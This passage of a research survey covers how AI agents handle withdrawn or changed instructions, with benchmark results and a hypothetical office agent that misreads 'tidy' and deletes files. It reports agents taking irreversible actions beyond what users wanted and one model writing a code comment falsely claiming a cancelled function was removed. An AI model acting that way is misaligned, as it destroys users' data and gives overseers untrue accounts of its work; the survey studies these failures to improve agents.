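Doyle's kind of system has to relabel statements when assumptions change. De Kleer wanted to compare several possibilities without repeating this work each time, so his assumption-based version labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let R stand for the 90-day reading and M for the assumption that the IT manager's message is accurate. "The tenders are clutter" is labelled with {R}. "The backup can skip the installers" is labelled with both {R} and {M}, since either assumption is enough.

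A statement holds if at least one of its sets is contained in the set of assumptions that the agent currently accepts. Before the correction, the agent accepts {R, M}, and both notes hold. Afterwards it accepts only {M}. The set {R} is not contained in {M}, so the note about the tenders no longer holds, while the note about the installers still does. The agent doesn't have to retract notes one by one, because the system worked out the labels when it recorded the inferences. However, the labels can become very long, because n assumptions can form 2ⁿ different sets.

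De Kleer's design also tolerates contradictory assumptions, because a contradiction affects only the conclusions that rely on those assumptions together. An office agent could therefore keep both readings of "tidy" from the first day and see which steps make sense under both. Listing old files would be useful whether the user wanted them deleted or filed. Deleting them would be right under only one reading, so the agent could ask first.

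### What this requires of an agent's memory

Free-text notes rarely contain what these algorithms need. From a line such as "the 2023 tenders are clutter", a later reader can't tell that the agent inferred it, or from what. Ding and colleagues found that derived records were neglected, and one obvious reason is that a program can't follow links that nobody recorded.

It would help somewhat if the agent saved three more things with each note: whether the note is an observation, a person's statement or a guess; which earlier notes it relied on; and whether any other reason would be enough on its own to support it. This is only a partial solution, because a language model doesn't report every inference explicitly, as the problem solver in a classical TMS does. It draws conclusions from everything in its context window, and the reasons it writes down may be incomplete or may not be the ones that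 influenced it. If the agent doesn't list the 90-day reading as a reason when it saves the note about the archive, the algorithm will keep a false note even though it runs correctly.

If it lists too many dependencies, a correction removes sound notes. The agent or a developer can sometimes reconstruct missing links by comparing notes with old transcripts, but only if the transcripts still exist. Marking an entry as out has no direct effect on a language model that can still see the text. Whether models stop using a withdrawn premise is an empirical question.

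### Actions and how far they can be reversed

A truth maintenance system can mark the marketing subagent's brief as withdrawn, but that doesn't stop the subagent or bring back a file. In *Revisable by Design* (April 2026), Zhai, Li and Wang offer a theory of what happens when a user changes an agent's instructions after it has begun to act. They object that users must usually either wait for a possibly wrong result or interrupt the agent and lose its progress.

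One theory treats a run as a sequence of actions, thoughts, observations and "injections", which are revisions the user can send at any time. It divides the agent's state into an epistemic state and a world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context and beliefs, which it can always roll back by cutting off the later part of the context. The world state is whatever its actions have changed in the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. This division suits a single session, but an agent that works for weeks has many of its beliefs in saved files and in other agents' contexts, so cutting off its own context won't remove them.

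Each action belongs to one of four classes:

| Class | Definition | Example from the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change the world | Listing old files |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Moving a file to a different folder |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action makes the result acceptable under the new instructions | Deleting a contract and asking the client for another copy |
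| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of a tender |

The scheme resembles the saga pattern in database theory, which pairs each step of a long transaction with a compensating step. Zhai and colleagues assign a class to each tool in advance, but on the shared drive a tool's class also depends on circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists and may be irreversible without one. The office agent had concluded that the nightly backup could skip the archive. Acting on that conclusion could have made later deletions irreversible, and so made the agent's misreading harder to correct.

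When a revision arrives, the agent has to choose a point to roll back to, a series of compensating actions, and a plan for continuing. The total cost is the cost of the compensating actions plus that of the completed work the agent discards. Under the central result, the Irreversibility Cost Principle, the consequence of an action that conflicts with the revised instructions depends on the action's type. An idempotent action leaves nothing to undo. A reversible action requires a reverse action, usually at low cost. A compensable action adds a cost that no algorithm can avoid, and an irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full.

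The principle follows directly from the definitions of the four classes, so it is more a clear framing of the problem than a surprising discovery. But it does imply that a more capable model can't reduce these costs after the fact. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the fix is to change the tools, for example by making actions reversible by default or postponing the irreversible ones. The office agent could move old files to a holding folder for a month before deleting them.

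A corollary is less convincing. The paper defines a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and concludes that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This would follow if the agent used every tool equally often and every action that was neither idempotent nor reversible conflicted with the revision. But an agent with a delete tool may use it often or never.

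### The Revision Absorber

The paper turns the theory into an algorithm called the Revision Absorber. It stays inactive until the user sends a revision, and then does three things:

1. It goes through the run from the beginning and looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. A language model judges each candidate.
2. It reverses or compensates every later action that changed the world, starting with the conflicting one. Irreversible actions go to a separate fallback procedure.
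3. It cuts the agent's context back to just before the conflict and has the agent plan again under the revised instructions.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this rollback point requires the least effort under three assumptions. Two of them are fairly mild: rolling back further must never reduce the effort of compensation or the amount of wasted work. If these two hold, stopping later would keep the conflicting action, and going back further would throw away more work.

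The remaining assumption is that the earlier part of a run is compatible with the revision as long as every compensable or irreversible action in it is. This is a problem for misreadings. On day one, the office agent saved the 90-day rule before it deleted anything. Saving a note is reversible, so the scan skips it. The algorithm would roll back to just before the first serious deletion, and the wrong rule would still be in the store and in the context. Zhai and colleagues argue that the agent can redo its reasoning after the cut, but it would still see the wrong rule when it did.

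The algorithm also undoes work in order of time, so it removes every step after the first conflict, including unrelated ones. De Kleer intended his dependency records to avoid this. On the shared drive, the first conflict happened early in week one, so an Absorber called in week three would have to undo nearly everything.

### The StreamBench runs

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on StreamBench, a set of three simulated office tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. They report 30,561 runs in total, although the parts they list add up to 30,842. Of these, 29,310 used a simulation with no real language model, so those runs measure how much work each policy discards rather than how well a real agent copes. The main test consisted of 1,008 runs using DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, divided equally among seven policies.

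In each run, the revision arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. For example, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue just after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. A separate DeepSeek model scored the result from 1 to 5, looking at the emails, bookings and payments as well as the agent's own account of them. The main comparison covers five policies, with 144 runs each:

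| Policy | Quality (1 to 5) | Discarded actions | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: the agent knows the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Full restart: compensate everything and begin again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Append the revision and continue without rollback | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
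| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

The Absorber achieved about the same quality as a full restart while discarding 14.6 times fewer actions. The two other policies, which Zhai and colleagues modelled on existing systems, scored 2.96 and 2.90. Although the Absorber discarded much less work, it needed only 9% fewer steps than a full restart and used 17% more tokens.

The timing also favoured it, because the revision came right after the conflicting action and there was hardly anything to roll back. In the simulated runs, it wasted 0 actions when the revision came early and 2.10 when the revision came after all the serious actions, compared with 7.67 for a restart. With the late revision, every policy's quality had converged to between 2.89 and 3.11. A user who notices a misreading after two weeks is much closer to this late case.

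Simply appending the revision closed 44% of the gap between ignoring the revision and knowing it in advance, and the Absorber closed 60%. The Absorber's lead was largest for revisions that added a restriction, such as a budget limit, where it scored 2.72 against 1.92 for appending. When the user replaced one requirement with another, the closest match to correcting a misreading, it scored 2.93 against 2.72. There was no real difference for revisions that only added a request.

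The breakdown by reversibility ratio is hard to reconcile with the overall result. Appending matched the Absorber at ratios of 1.0 and 0.25 and slightly beat it at 0.5. The Absorber was ahead only at 0.75. Weighting the four settings equally would give the Absorber an average lead of 0.04 points, compared with 0.29 in the main table.

Cancelled requirements are the closest match to a pure retraction. An agent that knew about the cancellation from the start scored 4.94, almost perfect, while the Absorber scored 2.94 and a full restart scored 3.46. Zhai and colleagues call cancellation the easiest kind of revision, but judging by their scores, this seems true only if the agent learns of the cancellation before acting.

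The results were weaker on two other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, over 300 runs, the Absorber scored 2.07, while ignoring the user scored 2.08 and a full restart scored 2.48. With GPT-4o-mini, over 224 runs, the Absorber beat appending by only 0.03. The paper's explanation is that rollback helps only if the model can make a coherent new plan afterwards. That seems plausible, and stronger models may gain more, but these runs don't test it.

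### Restoring an earlier state and keeping a lesson

A full rollback of the context would make the office agent forget everything since the first day, including why the user objected. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this with a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), which restores the agent's surroundings and context to an earlier point but carries a written lesson forward.

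The agent can request a rollback through a tool with a single field, in which it states its reason. A reviewer, which runs on the same language model, decides whether to grant the request. The reviewer also inspects the work every four to eight steps in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. If the reviewer approves a rollback, another component narrows down where the trouble began and picks the latest saved state unaffected by it. Before restoring that state, the system extracts a short memory from the work it is about to discard.

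This memory contains the task objective, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts, and an analysis of why the last attempt failed. It leaves out claims about the current situation because the rollback will make them false. For example, it can include "the key was in the drawer" as history, but not "I am holding the key".

Yu and colleagues tested RIR with three language models on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), and questions that require web searches and work with files (GAIA). With DeepSeek-V3, compared with an agent that had no recovery method, RIR raised success from 85.82% to 94.03% on the household tasks, from 67.89% to 76.75% on the science tasks, and from 34.87% to 37.50% on GAIA. Averaged over the three benchmarks, RIR beat the strongest alternative by 3.09 percentage points with Qwen3-14B, 6.57 with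 DeepSeek-V3, and 3.04 with Qwen3.8-27B. In one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, it lost to a method that restarts the task with a written lesson.

Both halves of the method, rolling back and passing on the lesson, seem to contribute. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the combination gave 76.75%, compared with 70.48% for the lesson alone and 69.37% for rollback alone. The choice of rollback point also mattered. With Qwen3.8-27B, always rolling back to the beginning gave 71.59%, worse than not rolling back at all (75.64%).

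These gains come from agents that recovered from their own failed attempts at a fixed goal, without correction from a user. Every rollback leaves the task objective in memory unchanged, so if an agent had stored "delete stale files" as the objective instead of "keep the shared drive tidy", the method would preserve the misreading. The reviewer's instructions state a related limit: "Rollback cannot fix a belief." If the agent is wrong about something that its memory already contradicts, the reviewer tells it to continue.

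In one failed run, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel first and could hold only one thing. Every attempt to pick up the cloth then failed with the message "Nothing happens," so the system wrongly concluded that the cloth was impossible to pick up and saved this as a fact about the environment. The fourth rollback went back far enough to empty the agent's hand, but the false fact stayed in memory, and the agent immediately took the towel again. It used up its 100 steps after nine rollbacks. A nogood is also a record of what not to try, so it is useful only if the diagnosis behind it was right.

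### Compensating actions and outside effects

A rollback can restore only what the system controls. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it covered the simulated environment, the agent's context and the files in a local workspace. They point out that restoring a saved state can't retract an email the agent has already sent. Even within the firm, restoring the whole shared drive to its state on day one would erase two weeks of work by the agent's human colleagues. The agent would have to restore the deleted files one at a time, which requires a log of what it deleted.

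Suppose the agent had also written to a client in week two to say that the firm no longer held the 2023 tender documents. The agent can compensate by sending a correction, but the client has read the first message and may have acted on it, perhaps by throwing away its own copy or asking another firm to redo the work. The correction is also a new action with its own effects, and the user may prefer to phone the client. By definition, compensation has to leave the world acceptable under the new instructions, and the agent shouldn't decide alone what is acceptable here.

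The order of the repairs affects how much the agent can save. If it restores files before it stops the subagents, the subagents may delete them again. Backups also expire, so if the firm keeps each one for 21 days, the files the agent deleted on the first day will be permanently lost on day 22, and another day's deletions will be lost each day after that. The agent should therefore stop the subagents and have someone suspend the expiry of old backups before it sorts through its notes.

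## Experiments within one session: instructions that are changed or withdrawn

In the office example, the user's correction arrives after two weeks of saved notes, briefs and deletions. Several experiments in 2026 tested an easier case, in which the user states the change outright and the whole conversation is still in the context window. The agent only has to stop following the old instruction, without searching a memory store or contacting other agents, but many agents fail at this.

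### Interruptions during web tasks

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, published a test in April called InterruptBench, in which a user interrupts an agent partway through a task on a website. They started from 165 existing tasks on a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's management system and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed first request and a later message that puts it right. The message is one of three kinds:

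- An addition supplies a detail that was missing.
- A revision corrects a detail that was wrong.
- A retraction withdraws a requirement that the user didn't need.

The first request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the original automatic check of the result still works. Each message is also supposed to be essential, so an agent that never receives it should get the wrong answer.

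The researchers first ran the agent on the flawed request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message, and let the agent continue with the website and transcript as they stood at that point. The table shows how often each model completed the corrected task, with figures in brackets for runs in which the agent never received the message.

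| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |
| Average | 36% (11%) | 34% (3%) | 34% (21%) |

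Agents succeeded about equally often with additions, revisions and retractions. But receiving the message raised average success by only 14 percentage points for retractions, compared with 25 for additions and 31 for revisions. Agents that never received the retraction still succeeded in about a fifth of cases, although the message was supposed to be essential. In those cases, either the requirement it would have withdrawn probably made no difference to the answer, or the agent had probably ignored that requirement from the start.

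Among the tasks that an agent failed without the message, agents succeeded with it in 23% of cases for retractions, 31% for additions and 32% for revisions. This comparison probably makes retractions look somewhat harder than they are, because agents solved more of the retraction tasks without the message, and those were probably the easier ones. Retractions also turned a success into a failure 45 times across the six models, more than additions and revisions combined, but mainly because there were more successes to begin with. About a fifth of the successes were lost for each of the three kinds.

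Most successful agents adapted within about ten actions of the message. After a retraction, the models took on average between 1.7 and 8.1 fewer actions than when they kept pursuing the outdated request. Additions hardly changed the number of actions, but Haiku wrote about 1,700 more tokens per task. The models wasted the most effort on tasks that they failed with or without the added detail.

In a separate test, the user sent up to three messages of mixed kinds. Opus succeeded on 5% of tasks with no message and 42% with all three. Most of this rise comes from the test's design, since the request remains wrong or incomplete until the last message arrives. Comparing the three-message results with the single-message results is more informative. Opus did at least ten percentage points worse with three messages than with one, while Haiku and Sonnet did about as well with either.

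Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when it came a fifth of the way through and on 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. They report that smaller models did worse with late messages, but the published figures look unreliable because Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results on all five websites at three of the four timings, which suggests a copying error.

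One failed run shows how an agent can acknowledge a new instruction without fully acting on it. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. It acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route.

### How much of the failure comes from the change

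InterruptBench's comparison runs contain only the flawed request, so they can't show how many of these tasks the agents would have completed if the user had made the right request at the start. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) makes this comparison with eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked on 125 tasks, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases, and received the final request either in one message or through a conversation in which the user replaced some requirements and withdrew others.

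The models completely solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when they got the request in one message, and between 18% and 26% in the conversations with the most changes. A long conversation can by itself degrade a model's work, so the researchers also built conversations with the same number of turns but no changes to the request. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for these long conversations and 0.469 for those with changes. Length therefore accounts for only a small part of the loss.

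In *DynaRev* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 181 web tasks. They object to interrupting every agent at the same percentage of its run, because by then one agent may have finished searching while another has barely started. Instead, the user's message arrives when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results. The messages add or replace requirements, but none only withdraws one. Some replacements apply only if the agent finds a certain condition on the website.

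A language model judged whether each agent's next few actions fitted the new request. They did for about two thirds of the messages, with hardly any difference between models. But a suitable first response only weakly predicted whether the agent would meet the changed requirements in the end. Claude Opus 5.5 eventually satisfied 68% of them when its first response was suitable and 63% when it wasn't. Seeing the office agent move three files into the right folders is therefore weak evidence that it will finish the job correctly.

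Corrections are difficult partly because the agent has to make them fit everything else the user still wants. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (October 2026) followed agents that had failed a check on their program and received an explicit report of the fault. Only 15.4% of these failed stages became fully correct within two further attempts. When an agent did repair the reported requirement, another stated requirement was unmet in 20.9% of cases, sometimes because the repair had broken it.

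### Withdrawn requirements that keep shaping the output

An agent can fail one of these tasks for many reasons, and the result alone doesn't show whether a withdrawn requirement was one of them. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, August 2026) isolates this cause with requirements that a small program can check. The user asks for a Python function and then adds several unrelated demands, each for an extra helper function with a given name, whose body may be empty. Later the user cancels one of these demands by name. The agent has relapsed if the finished program still defines the cancelled function and no remaining requirement calls for it. Mentioning the function, for example to explain that it is gone, doesn't count.

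The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters. When unrelated messages came between the demand and its withdrawal, the model relapsed in 1.1% of cases with two helper functions in the conversation, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. When the user withdrew the demand at once, the rates were lower but also rose with the number of functions, reaching 30.4% with eight. The demands all have the same form, so the model may continue the pattern and include the cancelled function along with the others.

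The relapse rate was 23% in the turn where the user cancelled the function, and it did not rise over the next eight turns. This suggests that in those cases the model never applied the cancellation, rather than applying it at first and later stopping.

Some programs had comments that contradicted the code. In one, the model defined the cancelled function and wrote beside it, "This was removed as per the latest instruction." Human raters who checked a sample of programs missed four relapses with comments like this, though the automatic check had caught them. Asking the office agent whether it has dropped the 90-day rule would be no safer than trusting such a comment.

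Zhu also measured how much influence each requirement has while it is in force, by generating several programs with the requirement in the prompt and several more with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place. Adherence is the share of programs that meet the requirement when it is present, and effect is adherence minus the share that meet it when it is absent. If the two shares are 95% and 94%, the model would nearly always have met the requirement anyway. If they are 95% and 5%, the requirement clearly changes the output. If both are 5%, the model is not following it. A signal from these measurements also predicted which conversations would lead to a relapse, scoring 0.897 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

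Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 cases each. The problem may be disappearing for requirements this simple, but it persists in commercial products. In November, *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested voice agents that can listen and speak while their tools are running. When the user withdrew a task during execution, OpenAI's GPT Live delivered 90% of the results the user still wanted, but avoided mentioning the withdrawn task only 40% of the time. Another agent, Realtime 2, avoided mentioning it 95% of the time.

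### ReBind: a ledger of requirements

Zhu's remedy, ReBind, keeps track of the requirements outside the model and works through the model's ordinary interface, without any training. It has five steps:

1. It enters each of the user's requirements in a ledger, along with a record of later changes.
2. It attaches a small program to each entry that can test whether the output meets the requirement.
3. When the user withdraws a requirement, it marks the entry with a "tombstone". The entry stays in the ledger but no longer applies.
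4. Before the model writes its answer, ReBind compiles a fresh statement of the task and a numbered list of the requirements still in force. The model receives this instead of the conversation.
5. It tests the output against the ledger and, if something is wrong, can send the model a report and ask for another attempt.

In the main comparison, every version could use up to three attempts and 4,000 tokens. The model relapsed in 25.0% of cases when the system could ask for retries but its checks didn't account for withdrawals. The rate fell to 2.5% when the checks used the ledger and the model received a report of each violation, and to zero with the freshly compiled statement. Most of the gain therefore came from detecting relapses.

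ReBind used about one and a half times as many tokens per delivered task. In a separate test with one attempt per task, 6.0% of the programs written from a compiled statement were so badly formatted that the checker couldn't read them, compared with 0.2% of those written from the ordinary conversation. Even if every unreadable program counted as a relapse, the compiled statement would still have a lower relapse rate.

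The same test included a cheaper option, a one-sentence reminder at the end of the conversation:

| What the model received | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant reminder | 14.0% |
| A reminder that the user had withdrawn the requirement | 8.7% |
| A reminder that also said what to do instead | 4.7% |
| The compiled statement in place of the conversation | 0% |

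The irrelevant reminder made no clear difference, so the useful reminders seem to have helped because of their content, not just because they added a sentence. The best reminder told the model to keep the program lean and to define only the helper functions it still needed. For the office agent, the equivalent would be "file documents in the right folders" rather than just "ignore the 90-day rule".

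### Whether to mention the withdrawn rule

A later experiment seems to contradict Zhu's result with the reminders. In October, Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, tested another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with users who added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. In an ordinary conversation, the model followed 13.0% of the withdrawn rules. This rose to 38.0% when the model also received an accurate list that included the withdrawn rules under a heading telling it not to follow them. When the list contained only the rules in force, the model followed 14.8% of the withdrawn rules, no better than with the conversation alone.

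Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Zhu's reminder was a single sentence about one cancelled function, while the list in *StateWise* repeated every withdrawn rule. The experiments also used different models and rules. A cautious developer would keep the record of withdrawn rules in the ledger, where a program can check it, and out of the text the model reads. If the agent had misread the task, the compiled statement would also have to include the user's explanation that tidying means filing, since the original words alone could lead the agent back to the 90-day rule.

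Outdated text in the conversation also seems to affect an agent's work, even when the agent knows exactly what the user wants. Zhang, Cao and colleagues had a separate model list the requirements that were still active and remove conclusions that depended on withdrawn requirements. Giving this list to the agent raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 that agents scored when they received the final request without the old conversation.

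Clearing the history doesn't always help, however. In *DynaRev*, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.647 when it carried on after each change and 0.648 when its history was cleared. Rewriting all the instructions so far as one up-to-date request, while keeping the history and the open web page, raised the score to 0.718 and saved steps. Starting again with a fresh browser lowered it to 0.586, because the agent had to repeat work that was still useful.

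Varshney and Yadav then tried to train the model to keep track of the rules itself. After the first stages of training, it could list the active and withdrawn rules perfectly in 92% of turns for the kinds of rule it had trained on. But it followed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11.0% before training. Practice at following rules seems to have also made the model more likely to keep following them after they were withdrawn. Training only on good examples didn't fix this, because the model never saw following a withdrawn rule treated as a mistake.

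Training the model to prefer the good response in each of 931 good-and-bad pairs fixed most of the problem. In most pairs, the bad response followed a withdrawn rule. The training cut relapse to 4.2%, and to 9.4% in a test that included unfamiliar kinds of rule, but the trained model did 6.5 points worse than the original on a standard test of following instructions. A model can evidently register that the user has withdrawn a rule and still follow it, so an accurate entry in the office agent's notes wouldn't guarantee that the agent acts on it.

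### Conclusions that should survive a retraction

An agent can also change too much after a retraction. For example, after the user withdraws the 90-day rule, the office agent should still leave the software installers out of the nightly backup, because the IT manager's message is a sufficient reason on its own. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether language models keep conclusions that still have support.

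In their simplest task, the model has to pick one of three candidates. The rule is to pick whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. Suppose candidate B has priority, and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. In the first stage, the model picks B. In the second, the experimenter withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the right choice would change to A.

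The study, published in November, used ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three existing sets of reasoning problems. In each column below, the first figure is for models that answered directly, and the second is for models that first wrote a short explanation.

| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Correct when the answer should stand | Correct when the answer should change |
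|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
| Tracking where a person is (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| Judging conclusions from premises (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| Deriving statements from facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models were much better at changing an answer than at keeping it when they answered directly. The 93.1% on the first task is less impressive than it looks, because a model could pass every case where the answer should change by wrongly excluding the candidate who lost priority and choosing the higher scorer of the other two. The same model would fail every case where the answer should stand. Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, as it was right every time the answer should change but only 17.1% of the time when it should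 stand.

The written explanations show one way this happens. Two of Google's Gemma models listed a candidate with 774 points as the highest scorer, although the candidate who had just lost priority had 837. They had removed that candidate from the comparison as well as removing the priority. Model size doesn't fully explain which models made such mistakes. Qwen3-32B kept 97.8% of the answers it should have kept on this task and Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.1%, while several other small models kept almost none.

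Telling the models to reconsider didn't help much. Park and colleagues tried instructions such as telling the models to judge only from the remaining evidence, or to keep the earlier answer if it still had support. Averaged over five models and four tasks, the best type of instruction improved direct answers by 3.2 points when the answer should stand and by 1.9 points when it should change. A general request to be accurate gave a 1.4-point improvement when the answer should stand. A user who adds "but keep anything that is still valid" to a correction shouldn't rely on it.

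Fine-tuning worked much better. Training the same five models separately on each task raised the share of answers they rightly kept by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models trained only on choosing candidates gained just 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tasks, and on FOLIO they became slightly worse at changing answers when they should. The models may have learned how withdrawals work in a particular test rather than a general habit of checking what still has support.

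These models gave up sound conclusions, whereas the models in the relapse experiments kept withdrawn rules. Making an agent react more strongly to every retraction is therefore not a safe way to prevent relapse. The office agent might reliably drop the 90-day rule but also discard what the IT manager told it about the installers.

### When the mistaken reading is the agent's own

In InterruptBench, the relapse tests and the candidate task, the agent has done little work before the correction arrives. A web task allows about 30 calls to the model, Zhu's model writes one program, and the candidate task has a single follow-up question. The corrections are also clear, and the model has read the withdrawn item in a message. Even the revisions in InterruptBench correct a mistake by the user rather than the agent.

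The 90-day rule is different, because no message from the user ever contained it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same situation in programming. A model makes an assumption about an ambiguous requirement and starts work, and three turns later the user corrects it. The correction is now in the transcript, but the plan, the choice of files and the unfinished code still follow the old assumption. With each new instruction, the model then has to repair work whose structure keeps reproducing the misunderstanding. The book recommends writing a single current specification and restarting from it. This recommendation is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the browser resets in *DynaRev* suggest that a restart should keep any work that is still useful.

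ReBind would also need a change to handle this case. Its ledger contains what the user asked for, so it would have an entry for "keep the shared drive tidy" but none for the agent's interpretation of that request. The agent would have to enter the 90-day rule on the first day, label it as its own guess and attach a check. The check would be easy to write, since a program could search the drive's log for deletions of old files. Getting the agent to make the entry would be harder, because an agent that misreads an instruction may not notice that it has chosen an interpretation.

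## Experiments on recognising a correction: implied changes and false accusations

In most of the experiments so far, the user stated each change explicitly. Suppose that in week three the user of the shared drive mentions only that auditors are coming in the spring to read the 2023 tenders. The user doesn't mention tidying, but the firm can't treat its old tenders as clutter if auditors want to read them. An office agent that only adds the visit to the calendar will keep deleting them.

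The opposite error is to accept a mistaken correction. Suppose the agent has learned to file documents, and a colleague writes that its new folders have broken the invoicing program. The real cause is an expired licence, which the agent can't see. If the agent accepts the blame and moves everything back, it undoes correct work and the program still won't start.

### Changes that nobody announces

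Chao, Bai and colleagues (May 2026) tested in *STALE* whether language models notice the first kind of message. They call the situation an implicit conflict, in which a later statement invalidates an earlier memory without the user saying so. In their example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, then months later asks how to recover from a broken leg.

In some of these conflicts, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

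The test has 400 scenarios, which a language model drafted and human experts checked and edited. Each hides the two statements in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation about other things. The researchers then put three queries to the model about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

- A direct question checks whether the model knows that the old memory is out of date: "does the user still commute by cycling?"
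- A question with a false premise takes the old memory for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day.
- A practical request mentions neither statement, but a good answer depends on the new one. Here the user wants a commute plan for the week.

A second language model marked the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on changes. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that store what the user has said and pass selected records to the model.

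| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% / 21.5% | 1% / 0% | 21.5% / 7.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
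| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

A model that noticed a memory was outdated didn't always act on the new one. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 76% of the direct questions about same-fact changes, but handled only 39% of the practical requests.

False premises caused the most trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the old memory as outdated in 92% of the same-fact cases, but it rejected the premise in only 30% of them when the question assumed the old memory still held. An agent that works for weeks may encounter such premises even when no user is involved. For example, each time a scheduled job called "Friday deletion" starts the office agent, it implies that the 90-day rule still applies.

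Nearly every system also did worse on implied changes. The office agent's notes about backups and tenders similarly depend on the 90-day rule without mentioning it.

Some of the scenarios require the model to make a bold inference. In one, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a person might reasonably think the user was on holiday.

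*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences rather than facts, and its November version covers 25 models. It uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally an event in a user's life changes a preference, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. To keep this realistic, the researchers had 160 people rate their own preferences over 13 weeks, and used the 83,024 ratings to set how often life events change preferences and by how much.

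The best model answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. When a preference had changed, all 25 models picked the outdated one more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong options. Some errors are understandable, since an event can suggest that a preference has changed without making clear what the new one is.

Two of the newest models scored no higher when they received only the relevant conversations instead of the whole history, so the models' difficulty doesn't seem to be in finding the right conversation. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the two models' accuracy by 11 to 22 points. A user who suspects that an agent has misread a task can therefore help a good deal by saying so plainly, even if the evidence is already in the transcript.

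### Deciding which records still hold

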